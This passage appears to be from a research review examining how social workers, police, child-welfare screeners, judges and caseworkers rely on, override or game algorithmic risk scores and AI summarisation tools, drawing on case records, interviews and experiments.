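Davies argues the models had little effect because his staff never relied on the scores. "They didn't understand it and they didn't value it," he told the journalists. The council says analytics never replaced professional judgement. Debbie Watson, a University of Bristol professor who specialises in child welfare, has led research on the project since 2022. She believes the use of the models seriously affected some young people, though neither article describes the cases she has in mind.

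Older documents suggest a larger role than Davies now describes. In slides from 2020, he called the database "ingrained in working practices", with 600 users and around 5,000 searches a month. Those figures are for the database, not the scores, but the same slides presented the exploitation models as products meant to become part of operational practice.

IICSA, the statutory inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales, reported that the system supplied a police operation, Operation Topaz, with a weekly list of children at heightened risk of sexual exploitation. The police compared the list with warnings in their own system and made a "victim list", which they shared with other agencies at joint meetings. An entry by OECD OPSI, an observatory of innovation in government, describes a new team in Bristol that used two tools, one of them covering criminal exploitation, as a "scanning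 feed" to spot potential harm.

Davies may be right about how social workers assessed a child once they had the file. But the lists also affected whose file people opened, even if a social worker did not believe the score. The worker who said that exploited girls did not "come up" was describing an influence on a meeting's agenda. The scores probably affected which children the agencies discussed. Whether any child was worse off as a result is unknown, and it will be very hard to find out without the code, the old scores or a record of how staff used them.

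Wilding and Burgess also obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of the force's models, covering 2017 to 2024, and gave them to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision, meaning that a large share of the people they flagged were flagged wrongly. A model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10 per cent for more than three years. The force replied that it had never deployed this model and that an automated process had kept auditing it.

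Low precision is common when the predicted event is rare. Suppose one person in 200 commits a burglary in a year, and one in 12 of the people a model flags does. The people flagged are then about 17 times as likely as the average person to commit a burglary, but 11 in 12 of them do not commit one. That might be tolerable if the police used the flag to offer someone a training course, but not if they used it to justify stopping him in the street. Eticas also found that the performance of several models shifted sharply over time, which is harder to explain by the rarity of burglary.

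The force uses a model in its Offender Management App, which was designed to hold data on around 300,000 people. According to figures the force provided in July 2025, the model correctly identifies one in three of the people who go on to offend, and one in four of those it flags do not offend. Among 300 future offenders, it would flag 100 and miss 200, and it would also flag about 33 people who do not offend. A police officer who only looked up flagged people would find the tool right three times out of four and might trust it. The Bristol social workers came to distrust their tool because they knew some of the people it had missed.

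The models the journalists name from this set predict things like missing persons and antisocial behaviour, so the audit cannot show whether the social workers were right about the exploitation scores.

### When the prediction is what the officer already knew

For *The ‘uberization of policing’?* (2020), Sandhu and Fussey interviewed 40 members of four British police organisations in 2017 and 2019, including frontline officers, detectives, analysts and software developers. A chief inspector introducing a predictive tool hoped that smartphones would soon send officers to hotspots the way Uber's app sends drivers to passengers. Many of those who had used such tools were less enthusiastic, partly because the predictions seemed obvious.

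A detective inspector who had tried a tool for domestic violence found that it recommended the people and places she already had in mind: "Well no shit, we knew that." The head of a digital policing unit was equally unimpressed by a prediction that retail theft would be concentrated in shopping malls. Davies says much the same of the early scores in Bristol.

An obvious prediction may well be accurate, so this complaint is about whether a tool is useful. It is also easy to overstate, because people who read a prediction tend to feel they would have made it themselves. The detective inspector could have checked by listing her own 20 addresses before looking at the tool's 20. If 18 matched, the tool's value would depend on the other two, which she could have followed up to see whether they were mistakes or households she had overlooked. The study doesn't report that anyone did this.

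The police in these interviews also distrusted the predictions because they knew how colleagues had produced the data. An officer decides whether to record an incident as a crime, which category to put it in, and whether to let someone off with a warning. One participant said that "hotspots get hotter". Another pointed out that police stop and search young black men disproportionately, so a tool trained on those stops would direct officers to young black men.

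In an invented example, ten drug offences take place every week on each of two streets. The police notice one in ten without a patrol and three in ten with one. If they patrol only the first street, they will record three offences there and one on the second, and a model trained on these records will send the patrol back to the first street. This effect is strongest for offences that the police discover themselves and weaker for burglary, which victims usually report whether or not a patrol is nearby.

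Many participants wanted police officers to use their own discretion to correct such bias. This is an odd remedy because the participants also said that officers' discretion had helped put the bias into the data. An experienced officer may know that a hotspot merely reflects last year's patrols, but she may also have a prejudice that no audit of the software would reveal.

Some of the most sceptical police officers said they would switch the tools off, and others said they would leave them on but rarely follow them. The chief inspector and a developer had foreseen resistance and planned to award points for going to a hotspot and completing a task there, with public recognition for the highest scorers. Officers who had heard of the plan expected to get around it by activating the software and then patrolling as they saw fit. The log of activations would make them look like keen users. Sandhu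 and Fussey do not report how many officers acted on these intentions.

In *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher drew on a randomised experiment in Philadelphia, where the police department assigned marked cars to some predicted grid squares and unmarked cars to others. The researchers rode with the officers, took notes, and talked to them and their supervisors. The officers complained that the predictions got places and times wrong, and they worried that the technology would push their expertise aside.

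They also objected that a patrol officer who has to stay near a square on a map cannot take as many emergency calls as her colleagues and may be slower to help one of them in trouble, so she seems to them not to be doing her share of the work. Even a perfect forecast would not have resolved this objection, and an interviewer who only asked whether officers liked the predictions could easily mistake it for doubt about the algorithm. Some of the officers in Philadelphia did find the predictions helpful and said the predictions had deepened their knowledge of the area, which few of the British interviewees reported.

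### Tools that took the decision away

For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families. They attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people. The agency used four tools, all closer to scored questionnaires than to machine learning. Caseworkers filled in the answers themselves and could see well enough what those answers led to.

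The state required the agency to use one of these tools, Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. CANS was meant to assess what help a child needed. The state also used the scores to calculate how much to pay foster parents, with higher rates for children with greater mental health needs.

As a result, foster parents who helped a child recover could lose money. If they protested, caseworkers raised the scores until the tool produced an acceptable rate, because foster parents who feel underpaid may give up the child, and another move can do lasting damage. A supervisor said CANS had become "all about the rate". The agency judged caseworkers partly on whether they submitted the assessments on time. In 18 of the 20 interviews, people expressed frustration at how little room the tool left for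 judgement. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to game it.

This substitution leaves even less trace than the one at the Dutch police station. The Dutch officers gave managers advice that did not come from CAS, and a manager could have discovered this by comparing their slides with the map. At the child-welfare agency, the caseworker chose the result first and then gave the answers that would produce it, so the file showed a properly completed assessment and a matching payment. It also contained an exaggerated description of a child's mental health, which a later caseworker might accept as accurate.

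The agency used another tool to look for signs of sex trafficking in foster children over ten. If the team ticked three "at-risk" indicators, or a single more serious one, it had to refer the child to a specialist unit. One case manager described a teenage girl with a long-term boyfriend. After looking at the indicators, colleagues began to suspect that he was a pimp. The case manager had earned the girl's trust over time and saw no reason for a referral, which would have given the girl a new case manager. Knowing exactly which ticks would trigger the referral did not let her act on what else she knew about the girl. Many participants still valued the indicators as a guide to warning signs they had not considered before.

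Most caseworkers did trust one tool, Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei). A team uses it to discuss and score seven aspects of a child's situation, such as relationships and the ability to regulate emotions, and to work out a plan together. It makes no prediction, and a case manager said it guided her thinking "but doesn't tell me what to do". The agency's leaders had resisted combining the seven scores into a single score because they expected people to manipulate an assessment tied to one.

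Leaving caseworkers free to decide may not be enough to make them trust a tool. Their trust in 7ei may also have come from the agency's support for it, since the agency had developed the tool itself, built its training around the same ideas and used it in every meeting the researchers attended. The fourth tool, which rated how well a placement was working, also made no predictions, but caseworkers found its categories vague and were indifferent to it. In 35 of 40 meetings they filled it in towards the end as a formality.

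Police and court staff elsewhere in the United States have resisted in similar ways. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin, draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Staff in both places feared that algorithms would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. Some dragged their feet and ignored the tools as far as they could, and some obscured the data that the tools depended on. Christin's earlier *Algorithms in Practice* (2017) also describes legal professionals who criticised risk scores openly, which lets the people in charge of a tool respond. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation without removing it. The caseworkers who adjusted the CANS scores are an example of this.

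Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that leaves more of the decision to the officer. The county's call screeners decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. They know what the caller said and can look up the family's records, which the tool condenses into a single risk score (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed staff there for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). How far the screeners relied on the score depended on whether they had information about the family that the model lacked, what they believed the tool could do, and pressure from the organisation.

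The screeners also knew that the score estimates the chance of serious child-welfare involvement over a long period after the call, while they were worried about whether the child was safe now. A high score for a family with a long history and a trivial new complaint can be accurate without being a reason to send someone today. If a screener rejects that score, an observer who compares her decisions only with the outcome the model was built to predict may think she is averse to algorithms.

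### The time and material needed to check

Hospitals offer a useful comparison because a radiologist usually has the same image in front of her that the software analysed. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied three departments of a large American hospital where radiologists used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. In all three departments, the tools often disagreed with a radiologist's first judgement without giving reasons, which left the radiologists less certain.

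Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer regularly used their tool's results. When a result differed from their own judgement, they investigated how it related to what they could see, which the researchers call interrogating the tool. They could not get an explanation from the tool, but they could go back to the scan and decide whether a suspicious spot deserved another look. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the tools contributed little to their final judgements.

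Such checking takes time, which is a problem when organisations buy a tool to save time. It also requires the original material and the skill to read it. The Bristol worker with the 30 names lacked the time and some of the material. She could email colleagues about a child but could not see how the police data had produced the score.

Such checking should be fairly easy with an AI tool that the British Home Office has tested. The tool uses a large language model to summarise interviews with asylum seekers, and the caseworker who decides the claim still has the transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. In the pilot, however, the summaries lacked references to where in the transcript each piece of information came from. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the designers left these references out on purpose to keep the technology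 simple.

The pilot ran for two eight-week periods in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first period and 45 in the second, with 15 in each comparison group. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, which cut review time by about a third. Some said they saved hardly any time because the summaries lacked references to the transcript. A caseworker who reads in a summary that the applicant was arrested twice must search the transcript to confirm it or accept it unchecked. The average time saved does not show whether caseworkers skimmed the transcript because they had understood the case or because they trusted the summary.

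After the first period, 26 of the 60 users answered a survey. Most (77 per cent) felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23 per cent were not fully confident in it. If these are percentages of the 26 responses, six people were not fully confident. The second survey drew only six responses, which the Home Office excluded.

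These caseworkers also saw better summaries than the tool would produce unaided, because technical specialists read every summary before the pilot used it and removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Any doubts the caseworkers had were therefore about summaries that had passed inspection. Those who were confident had never had to spot the bad ones, so their confidence is weak evidence of how they would cope without the specialists.

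The evaluation looked for excessive reliance by interviewing 11 users, none of whom felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of this, because a caseworker who never learns that a summary left out an episode of torture cannot report that the omission influenced her. A check of a sample of decisions is better evidence, and it found similar quality with and without the tool, though the published evaluation does not give the sample size.

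The Home Office tested a second tool at about the same time, an assistant that searches its policy notes on applicants' countries of origin. Users found that it gave sufficient information and references for 82 per cent of their queries, and only 5 per cent of the 39 people who answered the survey lacked confidence in its accuracy. The references may explain the difference in confidence between the two tools, but finding a passage in a policy note is also an easier task than condensing someone's account of persecution, and the two surveys do not seem to have asked about confidence in the same words.

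The minister Alex Norris told parliament in a written answer that all asylum caseworkers had access to the search assistant by November 2025, and that the department planned a full rollout of the summaries for the new year (Home Office, *Asylum*, 2025). In April 2026 he was asked how the department was monitoring the early use of both tools, and he began by explaining that caseworkers cannot use the summaries to decide a claim (Home Office, *Asylum*, 2026). This is true of the formal decision, but a summary could still shape what a caseworker looks for in the transcript, or whether she goes back to it at all.

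### Whether the distrust was right, and how common it is

An officer can have good reasons to distrust a tool even when she would do worse without it. A Bristol social worker noticed that known victims were missing from the list, and these were real errors. To say that the list was worse than her own team, she would also have needed to know how many victims the team missed. Researchers cannot get that number from interviews, because people cannot describe cases they never noticed.

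Answering this requires evidence about outcomes. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection with a sample of 4,681, randomly varied whether teams could consult an algorithm when deciding which reported families to investigate. Children fared better when teams had the tool, and the differences in harm between social groups appeared to narrow. The Bristol models used different data for a different purpose, so this result doesn't show that they were sound. But it does mean that an officer's belief that a tool is inaccurate or biased needs testing like any other claim, which is no longer possible in Bristol because nobody can rerun the models.

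Readers also cannot use these studies to estimate how many officers distrust their tools. Sandhu and Fussey found their interviewees through senior officers and then through the contacts of people they had already met, and they do not claim that their findings apply more widely. Saxena and colleagues studied a single agency, and the Home Office chose units that were available. Reporters usually cover a system after it has gone wrong, and they are more likely to quote the social worker who gave up on the list than one who used it without complaint. Officers who trust a bad tool have no problem to report, because they do not know that it is bad.

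A survey of a random sample of officers would give a better estimate of how common distrust is, but it would have to ask about more than whether they use the software. An officer might open the app at the start of her shift and then patrol where she likes. The software's log would count her as a user, and a survey might too if she thought her managers might read her answers.

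## What case records show about when officers follow or override scores

Allegheny County's call screeners have told researchers when they rely on the risk score and when they don't, but the county's records show what they did with every report, including those nobody would remember in an interview. To study overrides, researchers need to know what the tool showed the officer, what she decided and what happened afterwards. They had all three in Allegheny County, along with a software fault that made some of the scores wrong.

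### When the screen showed the wrong score

The county introduced its tool in August 2016. One of its models estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and another the chance that someone will report the child again. Each model gives every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the report for "mandatory" investigation, although a screener can still turn it down with a supervisor's approval.

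The county later discovered that database queries had been giving the tool zeros instead of real figures, so a family with several earlier reports could be scored as if it had none. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova obtained the scores that families should have received and compared them with the scores screeners saw. Most were the same or close. The researchers excluded reports without a score, reports the county was legally required to investigate, and reports on families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017, when screeners had the tool. The researchers compared these with decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was introduced.

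The screeners did not ignore the tool, because its introduction changed which families they chose. They sent about 45 per cent of reports for investigation both before and after, but among families whose correct score qualified for a mandatory label, the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Screeners sent families with the same displayed score for investigation at very different rates depending on whether the score was right, which would not have happened if they had followed the tool blindly. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation when the correct score was higher and around 30 per cent otherwise. Caseworkers offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores were understated, compared with 15 per cent of the other families they visited in that range. Screeners also sent 57 per cent of the families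 that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory for investigation, compared with 66 per cent of all families with the label.

The screeners could do this because they had the call and the county's own records, where the family's history was still correct. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. The researchers suggest that a list of reasons might have exposed the fault, but that screeners might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

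Screeners could have produced these results without noticing that a score was wrong. A screener could see a score of 12, find five earlier reports in the file and order an investigation without wondering why the score was so low. The study therefore shows that screeners used evidence the tool had missed, but not that they questioned the tool.

It is harder to say how much the wrong scores influenced screeners, because the fault did not affect families at random. A 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared families with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Families whose scores the tool had understated were more likely to be sent for investigation than those whose scores it had shown correctly. The low scores can hardly have caused this. These families were probably in more danger than even their correct scores indicated,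 and they were also more likely to receive services after a visit. The comparison rules out blind obedience to the scores, but the low scores may still have had an effect, since screeners might have sent even more of these families for investigation without the fault.

The 2022 version also found a hint of automation bias. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for families wrongly given a mandatory label as for similar families without one, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. This is compatible with the 57 per cent in the earlier version, because that version compared wrongly labelled families with all labelled families, most of whom really had high scores. But there were only 41 wrongly labelled cases, and the increase did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Screeners may also have relied on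 the label without trusting it, since a screener who disbelieved it had to ask a supervisor before turning the report down.

De-Arteaga and her colleagues wondered whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would be as independent. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool existed. The senior workers were also far more likely to send reports for investigation at the same score. Closer agreement is not necessarily worse, but an agency with high staff turnover could lose the people who know how to work from the records alone.

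### Why an override rate does not measure scrutiny

Managers can easily count overrides, but a high count isn't evidence that officers think for themselves. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 yes-or-no scores and 200 are wrong. An officer who never overrides leaves 200 errors.

Suppose an officer sees 1,000 scores, 200 of them wrong. If she reverses 100 at random, she corrects about 20 errors and adds about 80, which leaves about 260. If 60 of her 100 overrides fall on wrong scores, she corrects 60 errors and adds 40, which leaves 180. Her override rate is 10 per cent in both cases.

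In general, if the tool makes E errors and the officer overrides n scores, c of which were wrong, the number of errors left is

E − c + (n − c) = E + n − 2c.

This is smaller than E only if c is greater than n/2, which means that more than half of her overrides correct an error. Otherwise, she would have done at least as well by following the tool every time.

The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for an officer to improve on it by overriding it. When the tool is right 80 per cent of the time, an officer who overrides at random hits an error once in five overrides, so she has to catch errors at more than two and a half times that rate. When the tool is right 95 per cent of the time, she has to catch them at more than ten times the rate expected by chance.

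The condition assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, which people who work in child protection would hardly accept. Suppose that missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as investigating a family needlessly. Overriding a "no" is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 10 per cent, even though most such overrides will prove unnecessary. The officer should be more than 90 per cent sure that the child is safe before overriding a "yes".

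A low override rate is no easier to interpret, because an officer who reads every file and agrees with every score has the same rate as one who approves every score without reading the files.

Even the override rate can be hard to establish. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that Allegheny County's supervisors declined to investigate 21 per cent of children with the mandatory label. The figures in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* imply 34 per cent. The studies cover overlapping but different periods, and one uses the labels screeners saw while the other uses corrected scores.

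### Did screeners correct the tool's racial gap?

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether screeners made decisions fairer when they departed from the score. They used 51,750 records from after the tool's introduction, each describing one child in one report. They compared the screeners' decisions with a hypothetical policy based on the score alone, under which any score of 15 or above leads to an investigation.

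Under that policy, the county would have investigated 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The screeners, who had the tool's help, investigated 61.8 per cent of Black children and 52.8 per cent of white children, a gap of 9 points. The researchers conclude that the screeners reduced the disparity by looking at each case as a whole and adjusting for what they saw as the tool's limits.

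But part of such a reduction is automatic, because overrides that have nothing to do with race also shrink the gap, whether or not they are well judged. Someone who decided every report by tossing a coin would investigate half of each group and leave no racial gap.

The study's counts allow a rough check. Screeners turned down about 33 per cent of the children the tool alone would have investigated, and investigated about 42 per cent of those it would have passed over. If they had applied these two rates equally to Black and white children, the gap would have been 20 × (1 − 0.33 − 0.42), or about 5 points. The actual gap was larger than that. Among children below the cut-off, screeners investigated about 45 per cent of the Black children and 40 per cent of the white children. (The paper's text gives a higher number of white children investigated against the tool than its own table allows,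 and these percentages follow the table.)

This pattern isn't evidence of prejudice, because Black children on either side of the cut-off tended to have higher scores than white children on the same side. About 52 per cent of the Black children above it had the mandatory label, compared with 44 per cent of the white children. Screeners may have responded to the higher scores or to the facts behind them. But because of the pattern, the fall from 20 points to 9 cannot show that screeners recognised the cases in which the tool was unfair.

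In April 2022, the county told the researchers that it used different data for its own analyses and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The racial gaps remained fairly close to the original results, at 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for the screeners.

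The tool's advantage in accuracy did not appear in the new data. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and the screeners for 46.5 per cent. In the new data, the tool was right for 48.4 per cent and the screeners for 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew the claim that the tool was more accurate and said the data could not show which was more accurate.

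A coin toss would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The study counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. A cut-off that selects 58 per cent of children, as this one did in the new data, inevitably selects many who have neither outcome. The low figures are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether the tool's decisions or the screeners' were better, and they don't show that the scores were useless for ranking families by risk.

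Comparing the screeners with the tool alone also doesn't show whether the tool made their decisions more or less equal. In the new data, the racial gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced and 7.1 afterwards. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* likewise found no effect on disparities. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared changes over time between groups of reports and concluded that the tool had reduced disparities. Two of the three had co-written the tool's technical documentation, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

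The field experiment in *Better Together?* provides better evidence on such a question because chance determined when the tool was available. Access to the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. The researchers suggest that workers without a score may rely on stereotypes about a family's risk, which a low score can correct.

### Judges who receive a recommendation

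Kentucky has used formulas to assess the risk of defendants awaiting trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. By early 2011, judges could see whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk, but the rating came with no recommendation. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail, a payment in return for release, from defendants rated low or moderate risk.

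*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The method for calculating risk stayed the same, and high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation, served as a comparison group. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 per cent for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk ratings, so some of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off.

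Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no earlier convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges hardly need software to see that such people are low risk, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges, because if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. On this account, judges relied on the tool partly because they expected to be held responsible for mistakes, and not because they had learned anything from it.

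Judges still overrode the recommendation much of the time. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a lawyers' organisation, the median Kentucky judge released only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The two findings are compatible, because a judge who went from releasing 25 in 100 of these defendants without money bail to releasing 37 would have increased such releases by almost half while still rejecting the recommendation for the other 63. An override rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a tool influences decisions.

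*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises earlier work by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The law professor Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that for white defendants, "moderate risk was interpreted as low risk", while for Black defendants it served as a sign of higher risk. This would be the kind of selective adherence that worries Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. But judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which would widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

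Virginia courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. A low score brought a recommendation to keep the person out of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off, who should be nearly alike apart from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

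Yet judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the people who received it. Stevenson and Doleac found no overall fall in imprisonment for nonviolent offences and no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Many of the overrides concerned young people. The score counts youth as a risk factor because younger people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. Use of the scores raised the likelihood of incarceration for young defendants by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In the researchers' simulation, full compliance with the scores would have raised it by 15 points.

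A judge may agree with a high score's prediction and still think that prison is the wrong punishment. If she gives a 19-year-old a second chance for that reason and he reoffends, the records will show an override that made a prediction worse. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), describes judges' deviations from the scores as systematic and suggestive of other objectives. Calling these deviations algorithm aversion would assume that preventing reoffending is the only purpose of a sentence.

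### Outcomes that nobody can observe

The example of the 1,000 scores specified which scores were wrong, so good and bad overrides could be counted. Real records often can't show which scores were wrong, because the officer's decision affects what happens next.

Suppose a judge jails 100 defendants whom a tool had rated as safe to release. Nobody will learn how many would have committed a crime while free, so the records can't show how many of her decisions corrected the tool's errors and how many were errors themselves. She could have corrected anywhere from 0 to 100 errors.

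In child protection, the missing information distorts the figures in less obvious ways. If a screener turns down a report with a score of 19, no caseworker visits, and the child is less likely to enter foster care even if the home is dangerous. The override then looks correct. If she investigates a family with a low score and the help it receives prevents an injury, the investigation may look unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues point out that they had to judge the decisions the tool would have made by what happened after the screeners' actual decisions.

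Caseworkers offered services to most of the investigated families with understated scores, which suggests that these investigations were worthwhile. This finding has a similar limit, because it does not cover the families with equally wrong scores whom screeners turned away. The decision to offer services is also a judgment by another official, who may have relied on the same records as the screener.

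Researchers can recover some of the missing information where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so the lenient judges release some people whom the strict ones would have detained. What those people do after release gives some idea of what the defendants detained by strict judges would have done. This works less well if judges differ in whom they release as well as in how many. In child welfare cases, hospital records help because hospitals treat injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family, although parents may not seek treatment for injuries they caused.

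A randomised experiment such as *Better Together?* can show whether access to the tool leads to better decisions on average, but not whether a particular screener was right to turn down the family with a score of 19.

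## What experiments show about advice, explanations and reliance

Experiments can show what people would have decided, on average, without seeing a score, because they assign advice at random. Case records cannot show this. Only a few of the experiments use officials as participants.

### Advice that fits a police officer's experience

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked Dutch police officers to help close off the area around a crime. They invited about 400 officers from four local departments and used the answers of 124. Each officer read up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A map showed two places to wait for the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one.

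Chance determined whether the system recommended the place that police experience pointed to, and whether it gave a reason. For the cash-machine robbery, experience pointed to a place near the highway, because these robbers usually leave in fast cars. The officers rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7, with these averages:

| Recommendation | No reason given | Reason given |
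|---|---|---|
| Against police experience | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with police experience | 5.26 | 5.25 |

The researchers estimate that trust was 0.38 of a point higher when the advice matched officers' experience (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), which is about a third of the usual spread between officers' answers. Even when the advice went against experience, average trust was well above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The researchers therefore overstate the result when they conclude that police officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

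Giving officers a reason raised their trust by an estimated 0.13 points (interval −0.13 to 0.40), so the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect of experience. The reasons were also not very informative. One was that "suspects of robberies often flee via the highway", which most officers already knew. A reason that told them something new, such as where the last ten robbers in that town had gone, might have raised trust more.

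Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of following it, although the lower end of the interval was barely above 1. Trust was not randomly assigned, so this does not show that it caused officers to follow the recommendation.

The article is based on Selten's master's thesis, *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (2021), which was intended to compare officers' choices with and without advice. The published article leaves out the group that received no advice, on the grounds that it did not suit the registered hypotheses. The article is therefore better evidence of what officers trusted than of how many changed their minds.

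Selten and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias, the habit of accepting information that fits one's beliefs and discounting the rest. But an unbiased officer would also trust matching advice more. Suppose she is 70 per cent sure that the robbers will take the highway, and the system is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of her own errors. If it also recommends the highway, the chance that the recommendation is right rises to

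0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90.

If it recommends the other place, the chance is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

The officer should trust the second recommendation less but still follow it. If she were 90 per cent sure that the highway was the right choice, the chance that the second recommendation was right would be about 31 per cent, and she should keep her own choice. In this simple case, she should follow a recommendation she disagrees with only if the system's accuracy is higher than her confidence in her own choice. The police scenarios had no correct answer and the system had no known error rate, so the researchers could not distinguish confirmation bias from good sense.

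### Civil servants and stereotypes

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc brought the term "selective adherence" into public administration and tested for the behaviour in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction that a teacher would perform badly or well, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

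In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction, algorithm or expert, made no significant difference.

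The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants may also differ from the public for other reasons, or may have recognised what the experiment was about.

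The experiment compared the algorithm with a human expert, so "no automation bias" here means that participants did not give the algorithm more weight than the expert. They could still have given both too much weight, which would be a problem for a manager who wants officers to notice faulty predictions.

### Soldiers, cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject an algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If individuals change in the same way as they learn, a short introductory course could turn excessive suspicion into excessive trust. But the study compared different people at one time, so it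 did not test whether a course has this effect.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy. The cadets identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Their trust was better calibrated than that of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The researchers had thought the opposite might happen, with cadets more prone to automation bias, for instance because officers learn to value speed and may doubt their own abilities next to a machine's.

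The researchers think military training may explain the difference but accept that they cannot prove it. Cadets differ from other people in more than their training, and 55 per cent of those invited did not complete the survey. The public had also answered by June 2023, while the cadets answered in May 2025, when young people had far more experience of AI systems and their mistakes. Civilian students surveyed in the same month as the cadets would have made a better comparison.

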